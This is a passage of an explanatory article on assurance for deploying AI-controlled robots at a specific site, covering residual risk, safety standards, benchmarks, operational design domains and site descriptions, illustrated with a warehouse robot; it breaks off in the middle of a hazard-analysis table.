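# Physical AI deployment assurance: stating the remaining risk at one site, and who owns it

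## What a deployment claim is

Physical AI deployment assurance means justifying a claim about the risk that remains when a particular AI-controlled machine does particular tasks at a particular place. The claim states that risk and names the party that has accepted it. Physical AI, or embodied AI, senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine such as a robot arm, mobile robot, humanoid, drone or vehicle.

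Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of physical AI. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) proposes that such a system must perceive physical conditions, keep some representation of how things behave and what its actions cause, act through a physical interface, and use feedback from the results. The team distinguishes this from embodied AI in some cases. A simulated robot is embodied AI but not physical AI, while a network of traffic signals that adjusts to measured traffic can be physical AI without having a body. A robot working in a warehouse is both.

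Most robots at work today are older, simpler machines. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single task. More adaptable machines already sort goods in warehouses and drive taxis in large cities. Humanoid shipments were about 2,500 in 2024 and should reach roughly 82,000 in 2026.

### The decision to let a machine start

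Before any such machine works among people, someone has to approve it. In a hypothetical warehouse, the operator wants a wheeled robot with two arms to move totes, the plastic bins that hold stock, in one aisle. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movement commands.

The robot works 250 days a year, and people cross its path 40 times a day, which makes 10,000 crossings a year. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area around the robot and stops the robot when someone comes near. The harm at issue is contact with a person at a force above the limit that the operator takes from robot safety standards.

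The supplier can probably show that the robot moves totes well. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a paper from the electronics company Panasonic, Ando calls this capability evidence and distinguishes it from deployment evidence, which concerns whether people at a given site can set the machine up, recover it after a fault, update it and keep it under control. The operator needs more than a high success rate. Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of those mistakes might be totes set down crooked, but the operator needs to know about the ones that happen while somebody is walking past.

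Liu and Liu (2026) argue similarly in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* that machines that handle patients must demonstrate competence, but that the actions a hospital permits should also depend on how recoverable a failure is, meaning whether staff can detect, interrupt, and reverse or compensate for it, and whether its consequences stay within bounds.

The permission may come in stages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, sets out a path from demonstration to real use. Developers first test the software on recorded or simulated data, then run real hardware with inert materials, then supervise limited procedures under stop conditions fixed in advance, and then introduce deliberate faults and sensor disagreements. They should let the machine run unattended for longer or with more freedom only after completing these steps. An operator who followed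 this path would decide several times whether to grant permission, and would need new grounds each time.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic terms come from the international machinery safety standard ISO 12100, as quoted by Warren Forensics, an engineering firm. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard is a "potential source of harm", and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The robot's moving arm is a hazard whether or not anyone is in the aisle. The risk depends on how often people come within reach, how often the robot fails to stop in time, and how hard the arm would hit someone.

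Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken protective measures. The scanner should prevent most harmful contacts, but perhaps not all. Someone might step out from behind a rack too late for the robot to brake.

Other fields define risk, hazard and harm differently. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, keeps its own lexicon because several definitions of these terms exist. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, also counts damage to property, the environment, society and the mission as harm. It defines risk in terms of a "mishap", an event that results in harm.

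The choice of definition affects the final figure. A dropped tote that breaks its contents is a mishap under the defence definition, but the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 leaves out risks to property. The warehouse example counts only contact above the permitted force, so its residual risk excludes broken stock and injuries the robot might cause in other ways.

### Being safe and having grounds to say so

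Evidence is anything that helps show whether a claim is true, such as a test result, a calculation, a maintenance record or a log of near misses. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk. An assurance case is the structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

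Safety is a fact about a machine and its surroundings, while assurance is about what people have reason to believe about that safety. A well-built robot may pose very little risk before anyone has tested it in the aisle, and a dangerous robot may have a clean record. Suppose each crossing carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful contact. Over a year of 10,000 crossings, that averages one harmful contact. Yet a trial of 1,000 crossings over 25 working days would have about a 90% chance of ending without one (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), so an operator would be wrong to take a clean trial as proof that the robot is safe.

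*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against this mistake. It grades claims about robots from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, and at T0 it does not accept the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety. That would be too strong as a general rule, since clean crossings are some evidence of safety and a great many of them are strong evidence. For robots already in use, the survey gives more moderate advice, which is to read field records together with the amount of exposure behind them, because a clean record may come from light use, cautious staff, incomplete reporting or luck.

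### Where the idea comes from

Machinery risk assessment supplied the order of work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010) published ISO 12100 as a baseline for other machinery standards. Under it, a designer identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and then reduces them, first through inherently safe design and then through guards and other protective measures. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), also covers warnings and manuals for users, and thorough records of the assessment. This work belongs mainly to the machine's designer, who may never see the site where the machine is used.

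The practice of starting from an explicit claim comes from safety cases. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robot manipulation, cites three examples: Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw safety arguments as diagrams; UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems; and AMLAS, an assurance process for machine learning. It also uses "deployment assurance" to mean an argument that people keep updating as they learn from incidents and recheck the particular machine.

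Organisational risk management widened the question of risk from the machine to whoever has to live with it. BSI's *Risk management vocabulary* defines terms for anyone who manages risk, in any sector. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces that tradition's usual formula, which defines risk as the consequences of an event combined with their likelihood. The formula does not restrict the consequences to injuries or set a limit on acceptable risk, so two warehouse operators could reasonably make different decisions based on the same figure.

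No standards body appears to have defined "physical AI deployment assurance" as a whole, although parts of the phrase are in use. Cambridge Consultants' *Building trust into physical AI* offers companies "physical AI assurance" that begins with where a system will operate, who will interact with it and which outcomes are acceptable. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives, lists several things that are still missing, including shared terminology, safety assurance frameworks for machines that adapt, and a recognised way to test whether behaviour learned in simulation transfers safely to the real world. The two bodies want certification to apply to a specific operating envelope, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock, rather than to general-purpose claims.

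Yang and colleagues also found that no single framework covers learned intelligence, physical interaction, evaluation and governance over a machine's life. For now, any definition of the whole phrase therefore has to combine parts from several frameworks, and other people might reasonably combine them differently.

### Two close relatives

Two recent definitions come close to what the warehouse operator needs. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance claim as a statement in which the relevant stakeholders must have sufficient confidence before a system's assurance is established. In their top-level claim, developers state that, "throughout its lifecycle", the system will do its job and add no "unacceptable risks" when people use it within its "defined scope". The claim has the same wording for every system, so a reader can't tell from it what "defined scope" and "unacceptable" mean for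 the robot in the aisle. Developers must record those details separately, including the system's architecture, expected use and foreseeable misuse, and they also write narrower sub-claims.

Yang and colleagues put the particulars into the claim itself. They want it to identify:

- the system and model versions;
- the tasks, and the robot's body and tools;
- the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the robot may work;
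- the authority structure, meaning who or what may control the robot;
- the capability required and the criteria for acceptable risk.

They reject labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad because such labels leave out payload, tools and how close people are, all of which affect the risk.

The two papers also differ on how long a claim lasts. Yang and colleagues say a claim can lapse without any obvious failure, for example after a model update or a change of tool. Kapusta and colleagues also make assurance depend on continued monitoring and reassessment, but by writing "throughout its lifecycle" they promise that the claim will hold for that whole period. If the supplier may replace the robot's model next month, the operator will find it easier to defend a claim that has an expiry condition.

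The defence framework is stronger on acceptance than the survey. Under the framework, a system counts as assured only once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. The survey covers who may authorise or interrupt a robot, but leaves how to coordinate responsibility among model providers, manufacturers, integrators and deployers as an open research problem.

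Neither paper requires the claim to name one party that takes on the remaining risk. "Relevant stakeholders" could be six people, each assuming that another has made the decision. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* comes closer because it includes a governance control that settles who approves the integrated system, on what evidence, and who has the authority to stop deployment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that reports state who is responsible for unexpected consequences.

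Both definitions also include performance. A deployment claim can leave it out, since whether the robot moves enough totes to pay for itself is a separate question. Performance can still affect risk, because staff may be tempted to switch off the scanner if the robot stops at every shadow.

### The claim in six parts

Put together, these pieces give a sentence with blanks to fill in:

> This configuration at this site [ … ] leaves this residual risk [ … ] if these assumptions hold [ … ]. This evidence and argument [ … ] support that statement. This owner [ … ] accepts the risk. The claim is valid only under these conditions [ … ].

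| Part | What goes in the blank | In the warehouse aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and site | The exact hardware, software, model version, tools, settings and safeguards; the actual place, with its layout, equipment, people, tasks and working rules | The two-armed robot, its model version and its scanner settings; the one aisle and the people who cross it |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the claim relies on but does not itself establish | People cross about 40 times a day; the scanner detects anyone who comes near |
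| Residual risk | The harm considered, how likely it is and how severe, after protective measures | Contacts above the permitted force in a year of 250 working days |
| Evidence and argument | Results, and the reasoning that leads from them to the stated risk | Stopping tests in the aisle, with reasons to think that they represent a working year |
| Owner | The named party that accepts the risk, answers for it, and has the authority to restrict or stop the system | A named person or organisation that can halt the robot |
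| Conditions of validity | The limits within which the claim applies, and the changes that end it or call for a new check | No new model version, no change to the scanner settings, no busier aisle |

The assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, because some of them are built into the safeguards. Stanford Law School describes a safety layer that checks each action an AI model proposes but relies on the same camera view as the model. If a pallet blocks that view, the safety layer may approve the model's mistaken action. The aisle robot has a separate laser scanner, which helps only if it can detect a person the cameras miss.

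A deployment claim contains a statement about risk, the evidence and argument for believing it, and the owner's decision to accept the risk. The statement gives the residual risk for a particular configuration and site under listed assumptions, and it is true or false whatever anyone believes. The owner's decision doesn't affect the chance that the robot arm hits someone, or whether the estimate of that chance is correct.

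The definition sets no limit on the residual risk. Kapusta and colleagues also set no acceptable level, and Yang and colleagues leave the thresholds to standards for each domain. The operator could correctly fill in every blank except the owner for a robot that will strike someone hard once a year. A sensible owner would refuse that risk, and the sentence is not a deployment claim without an owner.

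## Why a safe robot does not make a safe deployment

Before the robot arrives, the supplier will probably give the warehouse operator several safety documents, such as the model's score on a safety benchmark, a reliability rating for the function that stops the robot, and a declaration that the robot conforms to a standard. Each describes a generic safety property, meaning a property of a model, component or product that is stated without reference to any particular site. Even if all the documents are accurate, the operator may not be able to tell from them how much risk the robot poses in the aisle.

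The number of people in the aisle is enough to show this. Suppose a second warehouse buys an identical robot with identical settings, but people cross its path 400 times a day instead of 40. Suppose also that each crossing still carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful contact. Over 250 working days, the expected number of contacts is:

- 40 × 250 × 1/10,000 = 1 a year at the original warehouse;
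- 400 × 250 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year at the busier one.

The operator of the busier site should expect ten times as many contacts, even though the robot is no more dangerous. To reduce that to one a year, the operator would have to cut the risk per crossing to 1 in 100,000. If ten times as many people share the crossings, each person's risk is the same at both sites, but whoever accepts the risk at the busier site is still responsible for an expected ten contacts a year.

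In practice the risk per crossing would probably change as well. People in a crowded aisle can block the scanner's view of one another, and staff tired of waiting for a robot that keeps stopping may start to squeeze past it. The risk could also fall, for example if everyone walks more slowly.

### What a benchmark score covers

An embodied-safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests for a model that controls a robot. Some tests give the model a dangerous instruction and check whether it refuses. Others have it carry out a task, often in simulation, and check whether it finishes without breaking a safety rule. The score is usually the share of tests the model passes.

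*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* finds this kind of testing fragmented. Some evaluations screen the robot's plan, while others check whether it completes the task safely, detects problems, recovers from them or touches things with acceptable force. Few safety benchmarks focus on manipulation, which is most of what the aisle robot does. The survey also treats safety as a property of the whole system, because a robot can follow a valid plan and still press too hard on something.

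A score also depends on the mix of situations in the test, which may be very different from the mix at the site. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenes, and the camera's view of a person is blocked in 100 of them. A model that handles 99% of the clear scenes and 60% of the blocked ones scores 95.1%. In an aisle where racks block the view in half of all encounters, the same model would handle only 79.5%. The operator can't calculate this from the overall score and would need the results for each kind of scene. The score could also make the robot look worse than it is, since the laser scanner might stop the robot in many of the scenes the model gets wrong.

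Test settings can change a score too. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a meta-analysis of robot benchmarks, a model called SmolVLA succeeded in 15, 10 or 12 of the same 20 simulated trials, depending on how the simulator removed noise from its images. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports that π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 391 of 400 trials under its documented settings, but in 365 when the robot made a different number of movements before the model received a new camera image. These benchmarks measure task success, but safety scores from similar simulators may well have the same weakness.

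### What a reliability rating covers

A safety function is something a machine does to prevent harm, such as stopping when a scanner detects a person. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 rates how reliably a control system performs such a function, using performance levels from a to e. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers installed industrial robots, refers to ISO 13849-1 and includes a compulsory annex on how well safety functions must perform.

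The levels correspond to ranges for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that could leave the function unable to protect anyone. The last column is based on a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 50 years |
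| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 167 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 500 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 5,000 years |

Engineers calculate the level because measuring it directly would mean running a scanner for 500 years. They use the failure rates of the components, how the components are connected, the share of faults the system can detect in itself, and the precautions against a single cause disabling two backup channels at once. The calculation assumes that people use the components under the conditions and for the lifetime that the manufacturers specify.

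Level d is common for robot safety functions. At 2,000 hours a year, it means fewer than 0.002 dangerous failures a year. The operator in the example expects one harmful contact a year, so failures of the stopping function would explain very few of these contacts unless a failure went unnoticed for a long time. Most would have to happen while the scanner was working as designed. A person might step out too late for the robot to brake, or a full load might lengthen the braking distance. The robot's arm could also reach a person's head before their feet enter the protected zone, because such scanners often sweep a single flat plane near the floor.

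The rating also leaves out the AI model, unless the model is part of the safety function. A robot that drives smoothly around people would get the same rating as one that heads straight at them and relies on the scanner every time.

### What product conformity covers

Product conformity means that a product meets a standard or a law. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is Part 1 and deals with the robot itself, including its mechanical strength, controls, stopping functions and instructions. It covers the robot's intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

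In the European Union, a manufacturer who follows such a standard can gain a "presumption of conformity" with machinery law once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Authorities then assume that the robot meets the corresponding legal requirements unless there is reason to think otherwise. The presumption applies only within the standard's scope. A table in the European edition of Part 1 matches legal requirements to the standard's clauses, and it marks the whole group of requirements on hazards from machinery moving around as "Not covered". The aisle robot spends much of its day driving, so its operator would need other evidence for those hazards.

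The manufacturer may never see the site, but it must warn users about the robot's residual risks, and those warnings would give the operator a useful starting list.

### The robot and the application

Part 1 treats the robot as an "incomplete machine". A new robot arm has no tool, load or task, so no one can yet say how it might hurt someone. Part 2 covers what ISO calls the robot application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. ISO notes that similar applications can carry different levels of risk, and compares handling a hot metal bolt with handling a box of paper tissues.

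The 2025 edition of Part 2 also avoids the term "collaborative robot", a popular name for robot arms meant to work beside people without a fence. ISO says this is because engineers can develop, verify and validate only the application as collaborative, not the robot alone. An arm that limits its own force might be safe to stand next to while it holds a sponge, but not while it holds a knife. The protection may come from the robot, from a separate device such as a scanner, or from both.

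Much of Part 2 therefore covers things that exist only once someone has chosen a site and a task. It includes requirements for layout, lighting, minimum distances and commissioning, and for checking biomechanical limits, which set how hard a machine may touch a person's body.

Warehouses count as industrial environments under Part 2, but the aisle robot falls only partly within its scope. Both parts exclude hazards from mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. ISO 10218 can help with fingers caught in a gripper, or with contact from an arm while the base is stationary, but not with the base driving into someone. Both parts also exclude hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. If the warehouse opened a collection counter and customers could walk into the aisle, the operator could not rely on ISO 10218 to cover the risk the arms posed to them.

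International standards for the driving part are incomplete. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, a category that may not include a given mobile robot. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* was still a working draft in mid-2026. It covers only the robot, and a separate part on integration is due to follow.

Humanoids are harder to fit into existing standards because many fall over without power, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can create a new hazard. In its proposal for a standard on self-balancing industrial robots, ISO explained that ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address risks from mobility, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not address industrial workplaces. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee stage by mid-2026, and it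 too leaves integration to a later part.

The United States already has standards for all three stages. ANSI, the national standards institute, describes a series called R15.08, with one part for the manufacturer of a mobile robot, one for adapting robots to a particular application and place, and one for the user, published in 2026. The manufacturer has to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable, and the operator can compare this with the actual aisle. The manufacturer's part is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained in how to behave around the robots, so it might exclude an aisle full of temporary staff on their first day.

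China is writing standards for humanoid robots quickly. Six national standards take effect in April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, which should reduce injuries almost anywhere. They also require robots to succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, though this mostly concerns whether a robot is useful. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is also consulting on plans for eight mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028.

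### The same policy in different places

If robots behaved the same way everywhere, the operator would mainly need to adjust for the number of crossings. Researchers have started to test whether they do by running one policy, the trained model that chooses a robot's movements, in several real places.

The largest of these experiments, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), tested seven policies at seven universities on the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They made 612 such comparisons and also scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The team used all these runs to produce a reference ranking. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, matched that ranking less well than the evaluators' paired comparisons did. A narrow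 test can therefore mislead people even about which policy is better. However, the experiment was designed to rank policies and does not isolate how much each policy's success depended on the university.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a policy can work in unfamiliar scenes and on different robots. The researchers used demonstrations from 289 environments to train a policy to pick up objects. In 250 trials on one robot across five unfamiliar scenes, it succeeded 83% of the time. On three other robot arms, with 100 trials each, the same policy succeeded 79%, 83% and 70% of the time. Groups at three outside institutions got broadly similar results. The reported margins are as wide as 18 percentage points either way, and the surroundings changed along with the robot, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

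*WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 25 demonstrations of lifting a bottle cap in Lab X. The model succeeded there but failed to transfer to Lab Y, which had a different gripper, lighting, bench colour and number of cameras. Because all of these changed together, it is unclear which one caused the failure.

The same team also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote new control programs in each laboratory. It first grasped the cap after about an hour in Lab X and 49 minutes in Lab Y. But the programs had different safeguards. In Lab X, the program simulated each movement first to check for collisions, while in Lab Y the arm stopped if the load on a joint went over a limit. The agent solved the transfer problem by creating a new configuration at each site, so a safety assessment of one program would not cover the other.

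In a smaller test, *MolmoB0T* (2026) tried one door-opening policy on three doors, each in a different real environment. The policy grasped the handle in all three trials at one door but was less reliable at the other two, which had their handles on the right. The researchers suggest this is because such doors were rare in the training data. Three trials are far too few to give a success rate, but the explanation is plausible, and an operator could check for that kind of mismatch between the site and the training data before buying a robot.

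Researchers have also changed one condition at a time, which makes the cause easier to identify:

- In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), switching off the lights inside a test box cut one policy's success at folding a towel from 60% to 7%, over 15 trials in each condition. Another policy coped better but still did worse on all three tasks.
- In simulation, *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* tested five models that had succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 trials with their original gripper. With either of two other grippers, they succeeded in only 1 to 30.

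These experiments measured whether robots completed their tasks, and none was designed to measure how often a robot hurt someone. A robot that can't find a tote might stand still harmlessly, or it might keep swinging its arm around looking for it. The results are good evidence that behaviour can change between places, but an operator can't tell from them whether the danger would go up or down.

Repeating trials in one place can't reveal how much places differ. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, show this with a formula. They tested two robots in two laboratories on shelves with randomly chosen doors, drawers and gaps. Their formula gives the uncertainty (the variance) of a robot's measured average success rate:

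> variance = (σ² + B/J) / K

Here K is the number of set-ups and J is the number of attempts at each task in each set-up. σ² measures how much the robot's true success rate varies between set-ups, and B measures the luck in individual attempts. Making more attempts in each set-up reduces B/J but does not change σ².

The same reasoning applies to warehouses. Suppose a robot's success rate averages 80% across many sites, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between them. A supplier's estimate from 100 trials at one site will typically be about 20 points off the true average, and running 10,000 trials there would barely reduce the error. Ten trials at each of ten sites would bring the typical error down to about 7 points.

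The operator wants to know the success rate in one aisle, and even a perfect estimate of the average would typically differ from that rate by 20 points. A hundred trials in that aisle would reduce the error to about 4 points. Harmful contacts are much rarer than failed grasps, so measuring their rate directly would take far more trials.

### Whether to approve the product once

There is still a reasonable case for approving a robot once for wide use. Testing is expensive, and companies want to install these machines in large numbers. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 robots of one model into warehouses over four years, if trials go well. If every site had to repeat every test, the cost could keep out robots that would spare people dangerous work.

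Common tests with fixed scenes and rules also make products easier to compare. An expert who helped draft the Chinese standards told Beijing Daily that companies currently use different methods to count how many parcels a robot sorts per hour, so buyers can't compare the figures.

Some faults are practically impossible to find at a single site. An operator with one robot can't confirm by testing that its stopping function fails less than once in a million hours. The manufacturer can examine the design and combine records from thousands of machines, and can more easily notice a software fault that affects all of them.

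Cars do not need a separate safety argument for every road. Under vehicle type approval, an authority approves a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. But governments have spent a century making roads alike, with standard signs, lane markings and licensed drivers, and the driver deals with whatever is unusual about a particular road. Even so, some limits are local, and an approved lorry still has to avoid a bridge that is too low for it. Warehouse aisles are much less uniform than roads, and the aisle robot has no driver.

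The operator can avoid most of the extra cost by reusing generic evidence as one part of the site argument. Suppose generic testing takes 5,000 hours of work and the checks at each site take 50. Repeating everything at 100 sites would take 505,000 hours, while doing the generic work once would bring the total down to 10,000. For the aisle robot, the work might divide like this:

| Generic evidence | What the operator can reuse | What someone still has to check in the aisle |
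|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | The model's known weaknesses, such as people behind obstacles | How often those situations occur, and whether the scanner covers them |
| Performance level d | The low failure rate of the stopping function | Braking distance with a full load, the size of the protected zone, and blind corners |
| Conformity with Part 1 of ISO 10218 | The design of the arms and the manufacturer's warnings | The moving base, the gripper, the totes, and who can enter |

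Reusing a safety argument saves the most work where sites are nearly identical. A company that builds 50 copies of the same fenced robot cell could make most of the argument once, then check each copy against the design. Those checks are needed because robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) notes. That study tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials per task on each. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that runs on a set of low-cost robot arms, ran each task on only one cell, so it doesn't show whether a result from one cell would hold in another.

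ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore favour certification for a specific operating envelope, which would extend this approach to less uniform places such as hospital wards. Someone would still have to confirm that a particular ward fits within the envelope.

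## Describing the site and the system

A description needs to be precise enough for someone to check whether a ward or an aisle fits within an approved envelope. If a claim covers "normal warehouse conditions", the supplier could argue after an accident that a wet floor isn't normal, while the operator argues that the floor gets wet whenever it rains. A good description would let two people look at the same aisle and agree on whether the claim applies.

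### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed way of describing the site and the system. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road features that must be present or absent. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining operating scenarios* gives the example of a self-driving car that may operate inside York's outer ring road, but only in certain weather and at certain times. It may never enter pedestrianised streets, even at hours when other vehicles can.

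ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the standard for writing ODDs, sorts conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), the environment (such as weather, light and connectivity) and moving things (such as other traffic). Its format lets writers include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in some circumstances. It also calls for objective boundaries. A limit of "less than 2 millimetres of rain an hour" is harder to dispute than "light rain".

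BSI (2023) calls the real conditions at the place where a system will work the target operational domain. Some of these conditions may lie outside the system's ODD. For example, the aisle robot's manual might require dry floors, but the aisle might run past a loading door that lets in rain.

Regulators have begun to require these descriptions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises draft UN rules that require manufacturers to describe an automated driving system's ODD and present a safety case for the system. A UN forum approved the rules in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

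Engineers still disagree about what an ODD is. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* collects six definitions, including "everything that an automotive system can be exposed to on the road" and the domain in which a vehicle can operate safely. The second would be a poor choice for a deployment claim. If the ODD means "wherever the robot is safe", the claim that the robot is safe inside its ODD is true by definition and gives no information about the aisle.

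### The site envelope

Ando's paper on deployment intelligence extends the ODD to robots in workplaces. Ando proposes a site envelope with three kinds of limits:

- spatial limits, such as space, lighting and obstacles;
- operational limits, such as work routines, network quality and how many people are around;
- cognitive limits, which concern what the model can handle, including unclear instructions, objects it may confuse, loads and forbidden actions.

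One way to write the condition is:

> z(t) ∈ S(t) × O(t) × C(t)

Here z(t) is the state of the whole system at time t, and S, O and C are the sets of acceptable spatial, operational and cognitive states. The multiplication signs mean that each part of the state must lie in its own set, so a robot that breaks any one limit is outside the envelope. The sets depend on time because limits can change during the day, for instance when a shift ends and the aisle fills up.

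Ando gives an example for each kind of workplace. A hospital delivery robot may be in a corridor on its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded, staff have changed their routines, or privacy rules stop it from collecting data. A robot arm may be able to grasp an object that its model can't identify as prohibited. A warehouse robot may avoid every collision but fail to finish its job because another computer system doesn't respond in time.

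The slow response in the warehouse example matters to a safety claim only if it could change the risk, for instance by leaving the robot standing across the aisle while people squeeze past it.

Limits often depend on each other, but the formula also makes it easy to treat them as independent. A heavy tote may be fine at walking pace but not at full speed. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN driving rules, similarly notes that the values of ODD attributes can be linked, as can the attributes themselves. Since Ando's sets can change over time, an operator can lower the speed limit whenever the load is heavy.

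Cognitive limits are the hardest to check because no instrument shows whether a model is about to confuse two objects, and Ando accepts that models may be overconfident outside their real competence. The operator should therefore replace "objects the model recognises" with a limit people can check by sight, such as a list of approved totes.

The envelope is part of Ando's wider idea of deployment intelligence, which is how well the model, robot, site and people together can recognise, preserve and update the conditions under which the robot's actions remain valid. Ando would report separate scores instead of an average, and require minimums for safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the site envelope. A robot that misses any minimum isn't ready, however well it performs its tasks. The proposal doesn't set universal values for these minimums, and nobody has yet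 shown on a large scale that the scores predict incidents.

The "deployment-evidence card", a short form for research papers, is more immediately useful. It records the robot, the real or simulated site, the number of trials, human interventions, set-up work, response delays, the safety monitor, the fallback mode and known exclusions from the envelope. Researchers must also list what they didn't measure. A warehouse operator could ask a supplier for the same card and read the exclusions first.

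### What to record

The main difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) points out that too little detail hides differences that affect safety, while too much produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Osborne and Hawkins suggest starting with a rough description and adding detail only when a design choice or safety analysis shows it matters.

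The operator could start by recording the physical layout, including the width of the aisle, its blind corners and doors, and any slopes. Wall and door materials can matter too, because a laser may not detect translucent ones. The floor affects braking, and light affects cameras. For an indoor delivery robot at York, Osborne and Hawkins identified light of 11 lux or less, roughly that of a dim street at night, as a possible problem. If the lights and the infrared camera failed as well, the robot would be effectively blind.

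The record should also describe the people at the site, including their training. "Staff" is too broad if it covers both a picker who works beside the robot every day and a temporary worker on a first shift. The record should include people whose work doesn't involve the robot, such as cleaners and maintenance contractors. Hawkins and colleagues would list adults and children separately for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because the difference affects safety.

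The record of tasks should separate what the robot does alone from what people do for it. In one of the York examples, a delivery robot carries packages around an office, but a person loads and unloads them. The operator also needs to know each object's size, weight and material, and whether it may be open or overfilled.

Foreseeable misuse depends on the workplace. Someone might hang a jacket over a camera, ride on the base, or jump in front of the robot to see if it stops. The supplier can predict some of this, but the people who work in the aisle probably know more about what their colleagues will try.

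The operator should also list the robot's connections to other equipment, including the warehouse software, the wireless network, conveyors, automatic doors and the fire alarm, and record what the robot does when each connection fails. For example, a robot that stops wherever it loses the network could block a fire exit.

Finally, the operator has to identify the configuration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists firmware, control settings, the model checkpoint (the saved version of the trained model), camera positions, tools and payloads among the things that can materially change results. The aisle robot's record also needs its gripper, maps, scanner settings and prompts (the written instructions given to the model). Prompt wording matters because a plausible action can become unsafe if the model misunderstands the goal or the instruction leaves out a constraint, as *Safe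 Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* explains.

Serial numbers and exact version numbers identify a system better than product names do. For files such as maps and prompts, the operator can record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. Two people can then compare codes to check whether a file has changed, without judging whether an edit was important.

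### From the description to the hazards

Hawkins and colleagues use the description of the operating context to work out what could go wrong. The context has three parts: the surroundings, what the system does by itself, and the scenarios it will go through. For each scenario, they would have engineers:

1. split it into steps, and mark where the robot needs information and where it must choose an action;
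2. list the possible states of the surroundings and the robot's options at each choice;
3. compare what is really there with what the robot has registered, and work out the outcome of each option;
4. write down each harmful combination as a hazardous scenario.

Their example is an indoor robot with an object in its path. If the object is a person in the aisle, part of the analysis looks like this:

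| What is in the path | What the robot has registered | What the robot does | Outcome |
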